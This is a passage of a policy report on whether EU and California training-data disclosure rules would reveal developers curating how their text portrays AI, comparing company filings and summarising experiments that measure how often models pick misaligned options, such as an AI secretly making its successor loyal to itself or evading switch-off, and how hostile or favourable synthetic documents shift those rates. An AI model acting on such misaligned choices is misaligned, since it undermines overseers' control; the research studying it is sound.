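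The state Justice Department, which the Attorney General heads, did request money for AB 2013. The governor's budget proposed one position and $340,000 for 2025–26, then $329,000 a year, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025). The money would come from a fund that collects penalties from unfair competition cases and was projected to end 2025–26 with $361.8 million. Staff recommended leaving the request open for the time being. One position might be enough to identify companies that have posted nothing, but showing that a company's stated purpose left out a filter would require access to its records and people able to interpret them.

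California does not appear to have taken any enforcement action under AB 2013 by early December 2026. Sharron and colleagues still wrote of "potential" enforcement in October, and Popular AI described it only as a possibility on 30 November. The law's requirements remain in force while a federal appeals court considers xAI's request to block them. The Attorney General has been willing to investigate AI companies over other matters. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over incidents involving the company's models, such as one at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The department added that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, which could include AB 2013.

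The state's easiest case would be over a missing disclosure, and a false one would also be a plausible target. If a developer wrote "to improve quality and safety", the state would have to persuade a judge that a true statement was too general. It could cite its own account of the law's purpose, Attorney General Rob Bonta's argument that the required information "will help consumers decide" whether to use one model or another, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The developer would answer that the Legislature required only a summary.

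### Does California reach further than the EU?

California's wording covers more filtering than the EU form. On the EU form, developers are asked how they selected parts of a large public dataset, but not why. California's question about processing applies to every dataset, including licensed books, users' conversations and small collections. It also arguably covers upsampling, which the EU form does not.

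The EU requires more detail about sources than California does. Developers there must name large public datasets, list the biggest domains they scraped and identify the models on the market that generated synthetic text, while a Californian summary can describe all of this in broad categories. The EU also has a fixed form, so readers can at least see which questions a developer has avoided. While the California bill was in committee, the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy warned that developers might publish documents too technical for the public to use unless legislators prescribed a format. The Legislature didn't prescribe one, and the more obvious problem has turned out to be summaries that contain very little.

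Enforcement differs even more. The EU has a dedicated regulator and fines tied to worldwide turnover, while California would have to build a case under a general consumer law. A developer therefore risks more by answering carelessly in the EU, even though California, unlike the EU, asks about purpose.

When a developer files both documents, readers can combine them. Suppose the invented developer filtered out 500 hostile documents and had a model write 500 favourable ones. Its EU summary would name the public collection it filtered and the model that wrote the new text. Its California disclosure would add that the developer processed data and, if the developer answered frankly, that it wanted its own model to be less likely to imitate deceptive AI characters. A reader would then know that text about AI had received special treatment, and could guess which way. If the developer wrote "to improve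 quality and safety" instead, the two documents would look like those of a company that had only removed spam and generated math problems.

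## Would a known method of portrayal curation show up on the forms?

The experiment that Tice and colleagues first posted in January 2026 is a good test case for the forms because they report exactly how much text about AI they removed and how much they added. They trained several language models that differed only in their training text about AI, then measured how often each model picked the worse of two actions.

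### The experiment

The models are small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion more tokens, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to prepare it for the format of the tests. One run cost about $35,000 in computing time.

The team compared an unfiltered baseline model with a filtered one. For the filtered model, it used its blocklist of AI terms and word pairs to remove documents from the training data. The list was designed to catch all 230 hostile documents in a hand-labelled sample while removing less than 10% of the training text. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, much of it harmless, including a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. The team replaced the removed text with copies of randomly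 chosen remaining documents, so both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

The other two models were trained on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of each stage (5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining). One model's documents show AI systems misbehaving, and the other's show them behaving well. The documents include mock research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction. Many of the favourable ones show an AI considering a harmful action and explain why it decides against it.

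The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. One is aligned, meaning the developers would want it, and the other is misaligned but benefits the AI. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents depict situations like those in the article questions. The team wrote none for the textbook questions, so those show whether the effect carries over to new situations.

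The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The two columns on the right are for models that went through post-training and were then told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Hostile documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
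| Favourable documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding favourable documents helped far more, and the improvement carried over to the textbook questions. Hostile documents did modest harm on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. Timing made a large difference. When the team added 500 million favourable tokens only in a short extra stage at the end, misaligned answers fell below 1% on both sets of questions. Adding the same amount of hostile text then raised them to 73.5% and 67.9%.

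Post-training narrowed the gaps without closing them. The model with hostile documents throughout its training ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one, perhaps because a model that has learned what bad behavior looks like is easier to train out of it. When the hostile documents came late, the harm lasted. In an earlier draft, Tice and colleagues also claimed that further training on ordinary tasks made models slide back towards their pretraining habits. They withdrew the claim, writing that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves", after the effect disappeared in a repeat test with more data.

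### How well the result has held up

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that either-or questions are a crude measure, that they could afford only one training run per variant, and that their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that large companies now use. Adding favourable documents lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. It gave no protection when the team later fine-tuned the models on bad medical or financial advice, which made all of them broadly misaligned.

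Two comparisons from the same work also limit what the result shows. The ordinary Olmo 3 model of similar size gave misaligned answers to 13% of the article questions after its own post-training, although its makers don't mention training it on special stories about AI. GPT-5.2 did so less than 1% of the time, so the questions are too easy to test leading models well.

OpenAI tried the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens of favourable documents and another on the same amount of hostile ones. On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the first experiment. In more realistic chats, both copies did as well as or better than a model trained on neither set. In tests where the model carries out tasks, neither set made a clear difference on average. Training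 on documents about alignment may help a model regardless of how the AI in them behaves. If so, a document's stance matters less than it appeared to in the first experiment.

Baines and colleagues, whose dispatchers abandoned their charter after a few contrary examples, also tested rules that appeared in the midtraining documents but never in the fine-tuning. Midtraining raised their largest model's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, a real improvement, though compliance was still too low to rely on.

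Adding text about values earlier in training may help. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, had a model write short first-person reflections, based on a list of values, into about a tenth of the training documents. The reflections made up only 0.55% of the tokens. Models made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas if they trained on the reflections from the start, but not if they got them only at the end. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one, though late insertion still made models harder to trick into harmful answers.

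The method clearly changes small models, then, and a developer may use it on large ones whether or not it works there.

### Two developers with 20 trillion tokens

Suppose two companies each start with 20 trillion tokens: 12 trillion from Common Crawl, 6 trillion from the company's own crawler, 1.5 trillion from commercial licences, and 0.5 trillion of math problems written by a commercially available model. One company, the deleter, removes 1% of the text because it shows AI as hostile. The other, the storyteller, keeps that text and adds 200 billion tokens of stories about trustworthy AI systems.

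Two hundred billion tokens is roughly a million and a half novels, so a model would have to write them. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion tokens, which would put the storyteller's bill at about $100,000. (The storyteller might get more for its money from mock news articles and papers. The team also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and these worked much less well.)

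The deleter ends up with 19.8 trillion tokens and the storyteller with 20.2 trillion. Both would report the size of their training data on the EU form as "more than 10 trillion", as would a company that stayed at 20 trillion. The deleter would have to discard about half its text to reach the next box down. A 1% deletion changes the answer only for a company that starts with between 10 and 10.1 trillion tokens. Even that company could avoid the change by replacing the deleted text with copies of other documents, as in the experiment.

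The list of websites would stay nearly the same if the hostile pages were scattered across many sites. Suppose the deleter's crawler collected text from 5 million domains, so the company has to list the largest 500,000. Even if it ranked sites by the text it kept rather than the text it scraped, a news site that supplied 300 million tokens, 2% of them hostile, would still have 294 million and would slip only a little. Only sites near the cutoff could drop off the list.

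Dropping a whole forum does change the list, because developers list only domains whose content they used. The forum's name disappears and the next-largest site takes the last place. But the name would also disappear if the forum had opted out, and developers don't have to name the sites that did. A reader could check whether the forum blocks crawlers today, but even if it doesn't, the developer may have dropped it for a reason unrelated to what it says about AI, such as bad spelling.

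A frank developer that deleted pages hostile to AI would mention the deletion when describing how it chose documents from Common Crawl, but a less frank one could probably leave it out.

The storyteller already reports synthetic data because its math problems are synthetic. If the model that wrote those problems also writes the stories, the company's answer stays the same, and if a different commercial model writes them, the company adds one name. Only a company with no other synthetic text would have to change its answer from "no" to "yes".

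A company could also have a model add reflections to existing documents, as Minder and colleagues did. The company could then argue that this only enriches the data, which would exempt it from this field. The argument is weak, because the new model trains directly on the reflections and the field expressly covers synthetic data for alignment. But if the argument succeeded, the company would not have to answer even "yes" in this field.

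**Public datasets.** Instead of commissioning stories, the storyteller could download someone else's published collection. The company's public text would then total 12.2 trillion tokens, so the 3% threshold for naming a dataset would be 366 billion tokens. The 200 billion tokens of stories would make up 1.6%, well below the threshold. The company would have to name the collection only if its public text, including the stories, totaled less than about 6.7 trillion tokens.

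A dataset's name could reveal a lot about its contents. The documents from the experiment are free to download, and OpenAI gives the collection's title as "discourse-grounded-misalignment-synthetic-scenario-data". But if a company copied the original recipe, with 5.5 billion synthetic tokens in a total of 555.5 billion, the collection would be about 1% of its training data and the company wouldn't have to name it. A company that added the text late in training could use even less. The 500 million tokens that worked so well at the end of training were 0.09% of the total. The same share of 20 trillion tokens would be 18 billion, although nobody has established how the necessary amount grows with the size of the model.

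Under California's law, both companies can report "more than 10 billion" documents, since each has around 20 billion at about a thousand tokens per document. Their answers about the purpose of any cleaning or modification matter more. A frank answer from the company that deletes text would include three of the four facts, all but the amount, while "to improve quality and safety" would include none.

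A developer that adds stories about AI to its training data can more easily avoid disclosing the practice. Adding new documents isn't cleaning, and it counts as a "modification to the datasets" only if the stories are treated as a change to an existing dataset rather than as a new one. The developer must disclose that it uses synthetic data, but it already used synthetic data before adding the stories, and it doesn't have to say why it uses it.

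The table compares each company's answers with those of a company that did neither. It assumes that the storyteller had a model write the stories.

| Form and field | Deleter | Storyteller |
|---|---|---|
| EU: size of text | Same | Same |
| EU: types of content | Same | Same, if the text already included fiction |
| EU: large public datasets | Same names; the sentence on selection changes if the company is frank | Same |
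| EU: smaller public datasets | Same | Same |
| EU: licensed, private and user data | Same | Same |
| EU: list of domains | Nearly the same; one name goes if the company drops a whole site | Same |
| EU: synthetic data | Same | One more name if a new model wrote the stories |
| EU: other sources | Same | Same |
| EU: opt-outs and illegal content | Same | Same |
| California: sources or owners | Same, unless the company names individual sites | Same, unless it lists the stories separately |
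| California: how the data serve the system's purpose | Same | Changes if the company is frank |
| California: number of data points | Same range | Same range |
| California: types of data points | Same, unless the company labelled text by stance | Same |
| California: intellectual property, licences, personal and consumer information | Same | Same |
| California: cleaning and its purpose | Still "yes"; the purpose changes if the company is frank | Probably the same |
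| California: dates of collection and first use | Same | Possibly a new date for the stories |
| California: synthetic data | Same | Still "yes" |

Every change in the table except a model's name, a date or a missing website depends on how frank the company chooses to be.

### A developer that didn't mean to

A third company has no view on how its text depicts AI. It runs a general quality filter that happens to remove more critical text about AI than favourable text.

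Quality filters do have side effects of this kind. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that they often exclude particular communities and topics, and that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar pages favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can get it past a filter meant to find educational material. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that classifiers picked up on features that have little to do with quality, such as length.

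These findings concern geography, style and length, so any effect on text about AI is a guess, and it could favor either positive or negative portrayals. A forum thread about a chatbot that lied to its user would probably score worse than a software company's clear explanation of how its assistant works. But a long, careful essay on the dangers of AI might score better than thin marketing copy. Filtering for quality also doesn't reliably remove toxic text, and *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most of it remained after filtering.

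Suppose the company starts with 300 billion tokens of critical text about AI and 100 billion of favourable text, and its filter keeps 40% of the critical text and 60% of the favourable. That leaves 120 billion critical tokens and 60 billion favourable ones, so the ratio falls from 3:1 to 2:1. The filter has removed 180 billion critical tokens, nearly as many as the deleter removed on purpose, but most of that loss has nothing to do with stance. The filter kept 45% of all this text. If it had kept both kinds at that rate, 135 billion critical tokens would have survived, so the difference between the two rates accounts for only 15 billion of the 180 billion lost.

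If the company never compared the two kinds of text, it can answer both forms honestly and completely with "we filtered for quality." California requires the company to state the intended purpose of the filtering, and the company did not intend the tilt.

Once the company has measured how its quality filter tilts the text about AI, leaving the tilt off the forms is harder to defend. The company can still truthfully give quality as the filter's purpose in its California disclosure. But the European Commission also requires other relevant characteristics of the data where the information is readily available, and the measurement makes the tilt readily available. The company could probably still omit it without breaking the rules. If it wanted readers to understand its data, it would add a sentence such as "our quality filter removed a larger share of critical than of favourable text about AI".

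The case is less clear if the company tries five quality filters and keeps the one whose model does best on safety tests, including questions like those in the experiment. Nobody has checked any document's stance on AI, but this method favours filters that happen to keep friendly portrayals. "Quality" would then be only part of the purpose, and an honest answer would also mention the safety tests.

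From the outside, this company looks just like a deleter that wrote "to improve quality and safety".

### Which method leaves the most trace?

If companies give the shortest true answers, writing new documents is the method that shows up most, because developers have to report synthetic data in both jurisdictions. Even then it is barely visible, and it doesn't show up at all if the company already used the same model for something else. If companies answer frankly, deletion reveals more, since the California answer would give the stance and the reason.

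Repeating documents would show up least on the forms. Suppose a developer's 20-trillion-token dataset already contains 50 billion tokens of favourable text about AI, and the developer includes that text five times instead of once. This adds 200 billion tokens without a new source or a generating model to name. Every mandatory EU answer would stay the same, and in California the developer would have to mention the repetition only if it counts as modifying the dataset. The developer could even keep the total at exactly 20 trillion by deleting 200 billion tokens of text hostile to AI.

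## What have developers actually published?

Small developers published the first EU summaries. In January 2026, five months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four others, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI, a company that trains only on licensed data. They also assessed a file titled "Data Summary" that came with Microsoft's Phi-4 model because it resembled the template, although Microsoft hadn't presented it as a public summary.

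*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published nothing to assess in March. Some companies had put a paragraph or two about training data in their other documentation. Open Future, which had proposed a stricter template, complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major developers were failing to meet even the weaker standard the Commission adopted.

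The large companies filed their summaries shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July, more than seven months after Google released the model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

Two of the three people who devised the scoring system work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has tracked the published summaries since. In August the lab had found 39 summaries and considered another 20 missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without one. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer listed in August, but ByteDance,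 DeepSeek and Tencent have since joined the list.

The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some entries are open to dispute. Fourteen entries are Google's, and one of those, "Gemini Flash 3.1 Lite", appears to be a model that Google names in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab objects to summaries that cover a whole family, because a company may train the members differently. Google's family runs from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so if Google had changed how its training text depicts AI during that period, one summary would cover models trained before and after the change.

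### What the grades measure

One person scores each summary on 242 questions, giving 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a missing or useless one, then multiplies each score by the question's weight. The questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, and those about accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score. A second person checks the result.

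The 64 graded summaries break down like this:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The 13 summaries that received a B+ or better for transparency come from developers such as Pleias, OpenLLM France, Aleph Alpha and Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. None comes from a leading AI company. OpenAI's summaries all received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

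These grades measure how well a developer filled in the template, not how much it revealed about its choices. The assessors leave out questions that don't apply, so a developer with simple data can get a good grade by writing very little. Bria had few details to disclose because it relied on licensed data, and its summary for Bria 3.2 has an A+ for usefulness. Only 17 of the 242 questions are about data processing, while 30 are about the document itself, including how easy it is to find and read.

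A vague answer can also earn a fair score. Meta used the same sentence to describe its text, its images and video, and its audio, yet the AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives that part of the summary 67.58% for transparency. By contrast, the Swiss AI Initiative lost a few points on its model Apertus for volunteering details that the assessors considered irrelevant to the question.

The grades are still somewhat useful here because the scoring rewards developers for naming their public datasets, which outsiders can then download and search for text about AI. But an A+ doesn't mean that a developer didn't change how its data portrays AI, or that it would have disclosed doing so.

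### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. It is one of the fuller filings from a large company.

OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for the size of its text data. It described the text as general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code and "other text", all "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The Commission's examples include fiction and press publications, but OpenAI mentioned neither. Novels and newspapers contain many of the portrayals of AI that a developer might want to change, and a reader can't tell from this answer whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on any.

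The words "curated" and "safety" are weak evidence that OpenAI filtered text based on how it portrays AI, because the company used nearly the same phrase for its images, audio, video and crawler material. The phrase seems to be a stock description of filtering in general. A company could use it truthfully whether it removed stories about deceptive AI systems or only spam, malware and sexual images.

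OpenAI named one public dataset, Common Crawl, without giving the release. Common Crawl publishes new collections periodically, so an outsider would need to know the release to compare the original pages with the model's behavior. OpenAI's entry for Common Crawl also omits how the company selected parts of the collection. In the next box, about smaller datasets, OpenAI listed "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering".

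The optional comments below are more specific, but only about copyright. When deciding which websites to exclude, OpenAI consults the US Trade Representative's list of markets notorious for piracy and looks for signals that a site has opted out. So OpenAI was willing to name a criterion, the outside list behind it and the reason. A similar sentence about AI, such as "we exclude pages that depict AI systems deceiving their users, so that our models do not imitate them", would give readers most of what they need.

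OpenAI had to list the top 10% of domains, by size, among the websites it scraped itself. It listed kinds of site instead, such as patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services and "community and general-interest sites". Without the domain names, readers can't even check whether a forum about the dangers of AI has disappeared since the previous model's list.

OpenAI also trained on data from people's use of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. These conversations are the closest thing to text about AI that a reader can identify in the summary. OpenAI explained how it reduces the personal information in them, but not how it chooses which to use.

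The answers about synthetic data come closest to addressing how developers curate text about AI. OpenAI listed GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated the data. It added that specialized models produce synthetic data for "targeted training objectives", including in areas where suitable text is scarce. It said these models may generate examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, multimodal understanding, safety and evaluation.

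Stories about trustworthy AI systems and examples of a chatbot refusing to help make a weapon would fit this description equally well. The stories have a targeted objective, they are scarcer than stories about dangerous AI systems, and a developer would write them for safety. OpenAI has also tested such stories in research, on a model similar to o4-mini. But refusal examples are a much more common kind of safety data, and nothing in the summary connects OpenAI's research on stories about AI with GPT-6 Astra.

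OpenAI reported that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on "a wide variety of tasks". It gave one example, professionals producing samples of office work. It left the optional field on data processing blank.

The table grades the main phrases on the scale used for the laws themselves.

| OpenAI's wording | What it describes | Closest of the four facts | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
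| "More than 10 trillion tokens" | All text | Amount, but only of the whole | Silent |
| "curated and filtered for quality and safety" | All text | Purpose, in general terms | Compatible with curation |
| "includes text from Common Crawl" | Large public datasets | None | Silent |
| "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | Private datasets | None | Silent |
| "community and general-interest sites" | Scraped websites | None | Silent |
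| "targeted training objectives" | Synthetic data | Purpose, in general terms | Compatible with curation |
| "a wide variety of tasks" | Data made by OpenAI and its vendors | Purpose, in general terms | Compatible with curation |

No phrase shows that OpenAI treated text about AI differently from other text, so none can show whether it favoured a stance or how much text was involved.

### How other large companies describe their filtering

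Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives no names in the box for large public datasets, only the statement that the data come from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Google describes its scraped websites using the same four sectors and does not mention fiction or news.

Google's description of its filtering is longer than OpenAI's. Google mentions quality filtering "to mitigate risks and improve training data reliability" and safety filtering in line with its commitment to developing AI responsibly. Much of this repeats its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, a general document about the model. Google says the filtering "may" remove irrelevant or harmful content, such as pornography, violence and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse.

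A filter for violence could change how training data portrays AI, though this would be a side effect rather than deliberate curation of that portrayal. A thriller in which military robots massacre a town might fail the filter, while a story about a helpful household robot would pass. If that happened often, the remaining text would portray AI as safer than the original did. It's unclear from Google's wording how strict the filter is or whether it applies to fiction, so this is only a possibility.

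Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Muse Spark, uses the widest range of terms for preparing text. Outside vendors and Meta's staff "curated and enriched" the data, using methods that included "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings". Summarizing a document means rewriting it, and a rating can measure anything raters are told to look for. Meta listed these methods in the field on illegal content, although the Commission's instructions exclude data selection practices from that field. The field is therefore worth checking for how a company selects text, even though a careful developer would leave that information out.

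Meta left out most of the names that the template requires. It referred readers to a web page for its crawlers and described the models that generated its synthetic data only as "a collection of generative AI models". It said their output included "ideal responses" and image captions. Most of these responses probably concern recipes, homework and code, but an ideal response to "would you lie to avoid being switched off?" would be text about AI with a definite stance. Meta didn't describe what makes a response ideal.

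The summary links to a page about the purpose of Meta's data, where Meta writes that public content from its products helps its models "behave in a way that's aligned with people's expectations". This is the closest any of these companies comes to connecting training text with a model's character. But the text consists of people's Facebook and Instagram posts, which Meta selected by source, and Meta doesn't say how those posts depict AI.

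OpenAI, Google and Meta do not mention stance, viewpoint, opinion or personality in their summaries, and they use the word "behavior" only in connection with web crawlers. All three report using people's interactions with their AI products, so some text involving AI went into the models, but how the companies selected it is unknown.

Microsoft's filings vary more. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the Phi-4 document a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, the lowest grades of any summary so far. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The section on user data was missing. The document scored 3.7% for transparency on public datasets and 0% on scraped data, but 87% for presentation. Microsoft's newer MAI models have a C+ for transparency, and 12 of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade are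 Microsoft's.

The French company Mistral AI is blunter than the others. On a help page, it writes, "We do not disclose the datasets used to train our models", and adds that keeping the datasets and "training logic" private protects its intellectual property and helps maintain quality. It does publish EU summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* gives one of them a C on both measures and notes that the summary lacks a list of scraped domains and a full list of large public datasets. The lab also found it largely identical to the summaries for the other Ministral 3 models. The summary, Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), is dated 31 July 2025, four months before the model's release on 2 December, so the date may be left over from an earlier document.

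xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) came out on 8 July, six days before the model reached the EU market. xAI reported the largest size range for text, images, audio and video, and said that it had drawn on all six categories of source in the template, as noted by Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Maynard, who compiles the answers from different companies into a dataset, finds that the categories of source reveal real differences between developers, while the size ranges often lump very different models together.

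A few developers do differ in how much training text they report. Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the top size range for text and Microsoft's Phi-4 models in the middle one. These ranges would not help a reader find text about AI.

In August the company, now filing as SpacexAI, published a second version of its summary to cover Grok 4.6, which it made by fine-tuning Grok 4.5. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated the day Grok 4.6 came out. A small collection of text about AI would stand out more in a summary like this than in one covering a whole model family, but readers would still need the company to say what the collection was about.

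The companies' answers are so broad that they could describe almost any modern language model. No disclosure about AI text appears to be hidden in an unexpected field, so the filings add little to what was known about whether the companies curate portrayals of AI.

### What a small developer managed to explain

SpeakLeash, which fine-tuned a Mistral model to produce its Polish model Bielik, gave a short but informative answer in the optional comments on the general characteristics of its data. It described the dataset's purposes and its regional and linguistic focus. The data draw on Polish and EU legal and administrative material and include Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two languages spoken by minorities in Poland.

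SpeakLeash singled out particular kinds of text and explained what they were for. Its explanation has nothing to do with AI, but a disclosure of how a developer curated portrayals of AI would need the same form. A sentence such as "We included stories about AI systems that report their own mistakes, to make the model more honest" would fit in the same box and take up no more space. The European Commission describes the template as a "common minimal baseline", so developers are free to add a sentence like this.

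SpeakLeash had an easier job than OpenAI because it was describing a fine-tuned model with a clear national purpose and had a reason to advertise its coverage of small languages. A company that adds stories about honest AI systems to its training data may worry that critics will accuse it of teaching its model propaganda. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the template has no room for developers to describe how they curate data.

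The Apertus summary is more complete. The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field and marked those that didn't apply. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the summary 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, the highest scores of the first five summaries, and recommend it as an example for other developers. It also received 100% for its account of data processing, but a summary can get that score without describing quality filters.

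Bielik has a C+ for usefulness, well below Apertus, partly because SpeakLeash referred readers to other documents for its list of public datasets. Readers who want to know how developers curate text about AI might still prefer SpeakLeash's explanations of its purposes to a more complete list of dataset names.

### OpenAI's California disclosure

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's generative AI systems in fewer than 300 words. A reader therefore can't compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra, or see whether OpenAI changed anything between them.

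OpenAI covers most of the twelve topics in a phrase each. It says it uses public data, data from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Its datasets contain "trillions of tokens" and may include copyrighted work and personal information. It says they help its systems "better understand human language and the world". OpenAI also says it uses synthetic data, but gives no further detail.

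The disclosure topic that could reveal how developers curate portrayals of AI is the purpose of cleaning and modifying the data. OpenAI says it uses "a variety of techniques" to process its datasets "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models". The weak reading of AB 2013 allows answers like "to improve quality and safety", and OpenAI's is even less specific because it leaves out safety.

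That omission is odd because OpenAI's EU summary repeatedly gives safety as a reason for filtering. OpenAI may regard safety as part of performance. If it doesn't, the California page lists only some of the purposes, which makes it incomplete on the strong reading of the law. A regulator could raise this without access to OpenAI's records, since both documents are public.

The dates don't match well either. On the California page, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018, but in the EU summary it gives the collection period for its crawled data as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the 2013 date presumably refers to pages somebody else collected. The discrepancy may be innocent, but it shows that companies can interpret a simple question about dates loosely.

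Other early California filings seem no more revealing. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls early compliance with the two laws "broad and vague" at best. Orr uses OpenAI's page as an example and compares such disclosures to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

Orr doubts that more detail of the same kind would fix this. Knowing what is in a dataset doesn't tell people why it is there, and companies write their documentation afterwards, making improvised decisions look orderly. This argument is strong for filtering, because a complete list of the pages that OpenAI kept would not show why others were missing. Readers would have to compare the list with the original collection even to learn that pages were missing.

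The contents of text that a developer adds can reveal more than Orr acknowledges. If OpenAI disclosed that its synthetic data included 100 billion tokens of stories about AI systems that accept being switched off, most readers could infer why. In current filings, companies describe synthetic text by its format or general objective, so readers learn neither what it contains nor why the developer added it.

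### How the European Commission has responded

When the news site Euractiv asked about the missing summaries in January 2026, Google and OpenAI said they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't reply, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. In a headline on 7 August, Euractiv described AI labs as "at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures".

The lab complained that week mostly about missing facts. It wrote that no developer had named the websites it scraped. Companies that used Common Crawl mostly failed to identify the version, and some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers. The lab also objected to hedged language. Microsoft, for example, said it "may" use a given method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used that method for the model in question. xAI's answer about removing illegal content didn't mention child sexual abuse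 material.

Some of the documents were also hard to find. The lab found several by accident on pages separate from the model's other documentation, and OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. The Commission wants developers to publish these documents where people would look for information about the model.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. On 26 August, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She said that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions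 about copyright. It had asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

The most advanced developers also had to answer questions about security, outside testing of their models and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen mentioned no questions about how developers select text or what they want a model to learn from it. The requests about training data were mainly about copyright, which is consistent with the Commission's purposes for the template.

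The AI Office is still investigating whether companies have complied with the summary requirement, according to the AI Accountability Lab. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work on 16 November. No company appears to have been fined over a training summary as of early December 2026.

If the AI Office insists on complete answers, the public will get the names of websites and datasets, which should help authors and publishers considerably. The most relevant answer for understanding how developers curate text about AI is their explanation of how they selected parts of a large dataset. But OpenAI could complete its entry for Common Crawl just by copying "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering" from the box below.

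## Do Anthropic's filings show the AI stories it says it trains on?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has said publicly that it trains its models on stories about well-behaved AI systems. Its filings are therefore the best available test of the two laws, because readers can check whether they reveal a practice that is already known. When OpenAI, Google or Meta gives a vague answer about synthetic text, outsiders can't tell whether the company left out stories about AI or never had any.

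They know this from *Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues published on Anthropic's research blog on 8 May 2026. The post, written for other researchers, includes several of the prompts the team used to generate the text.

### Why Anthropic wrote stories about AI

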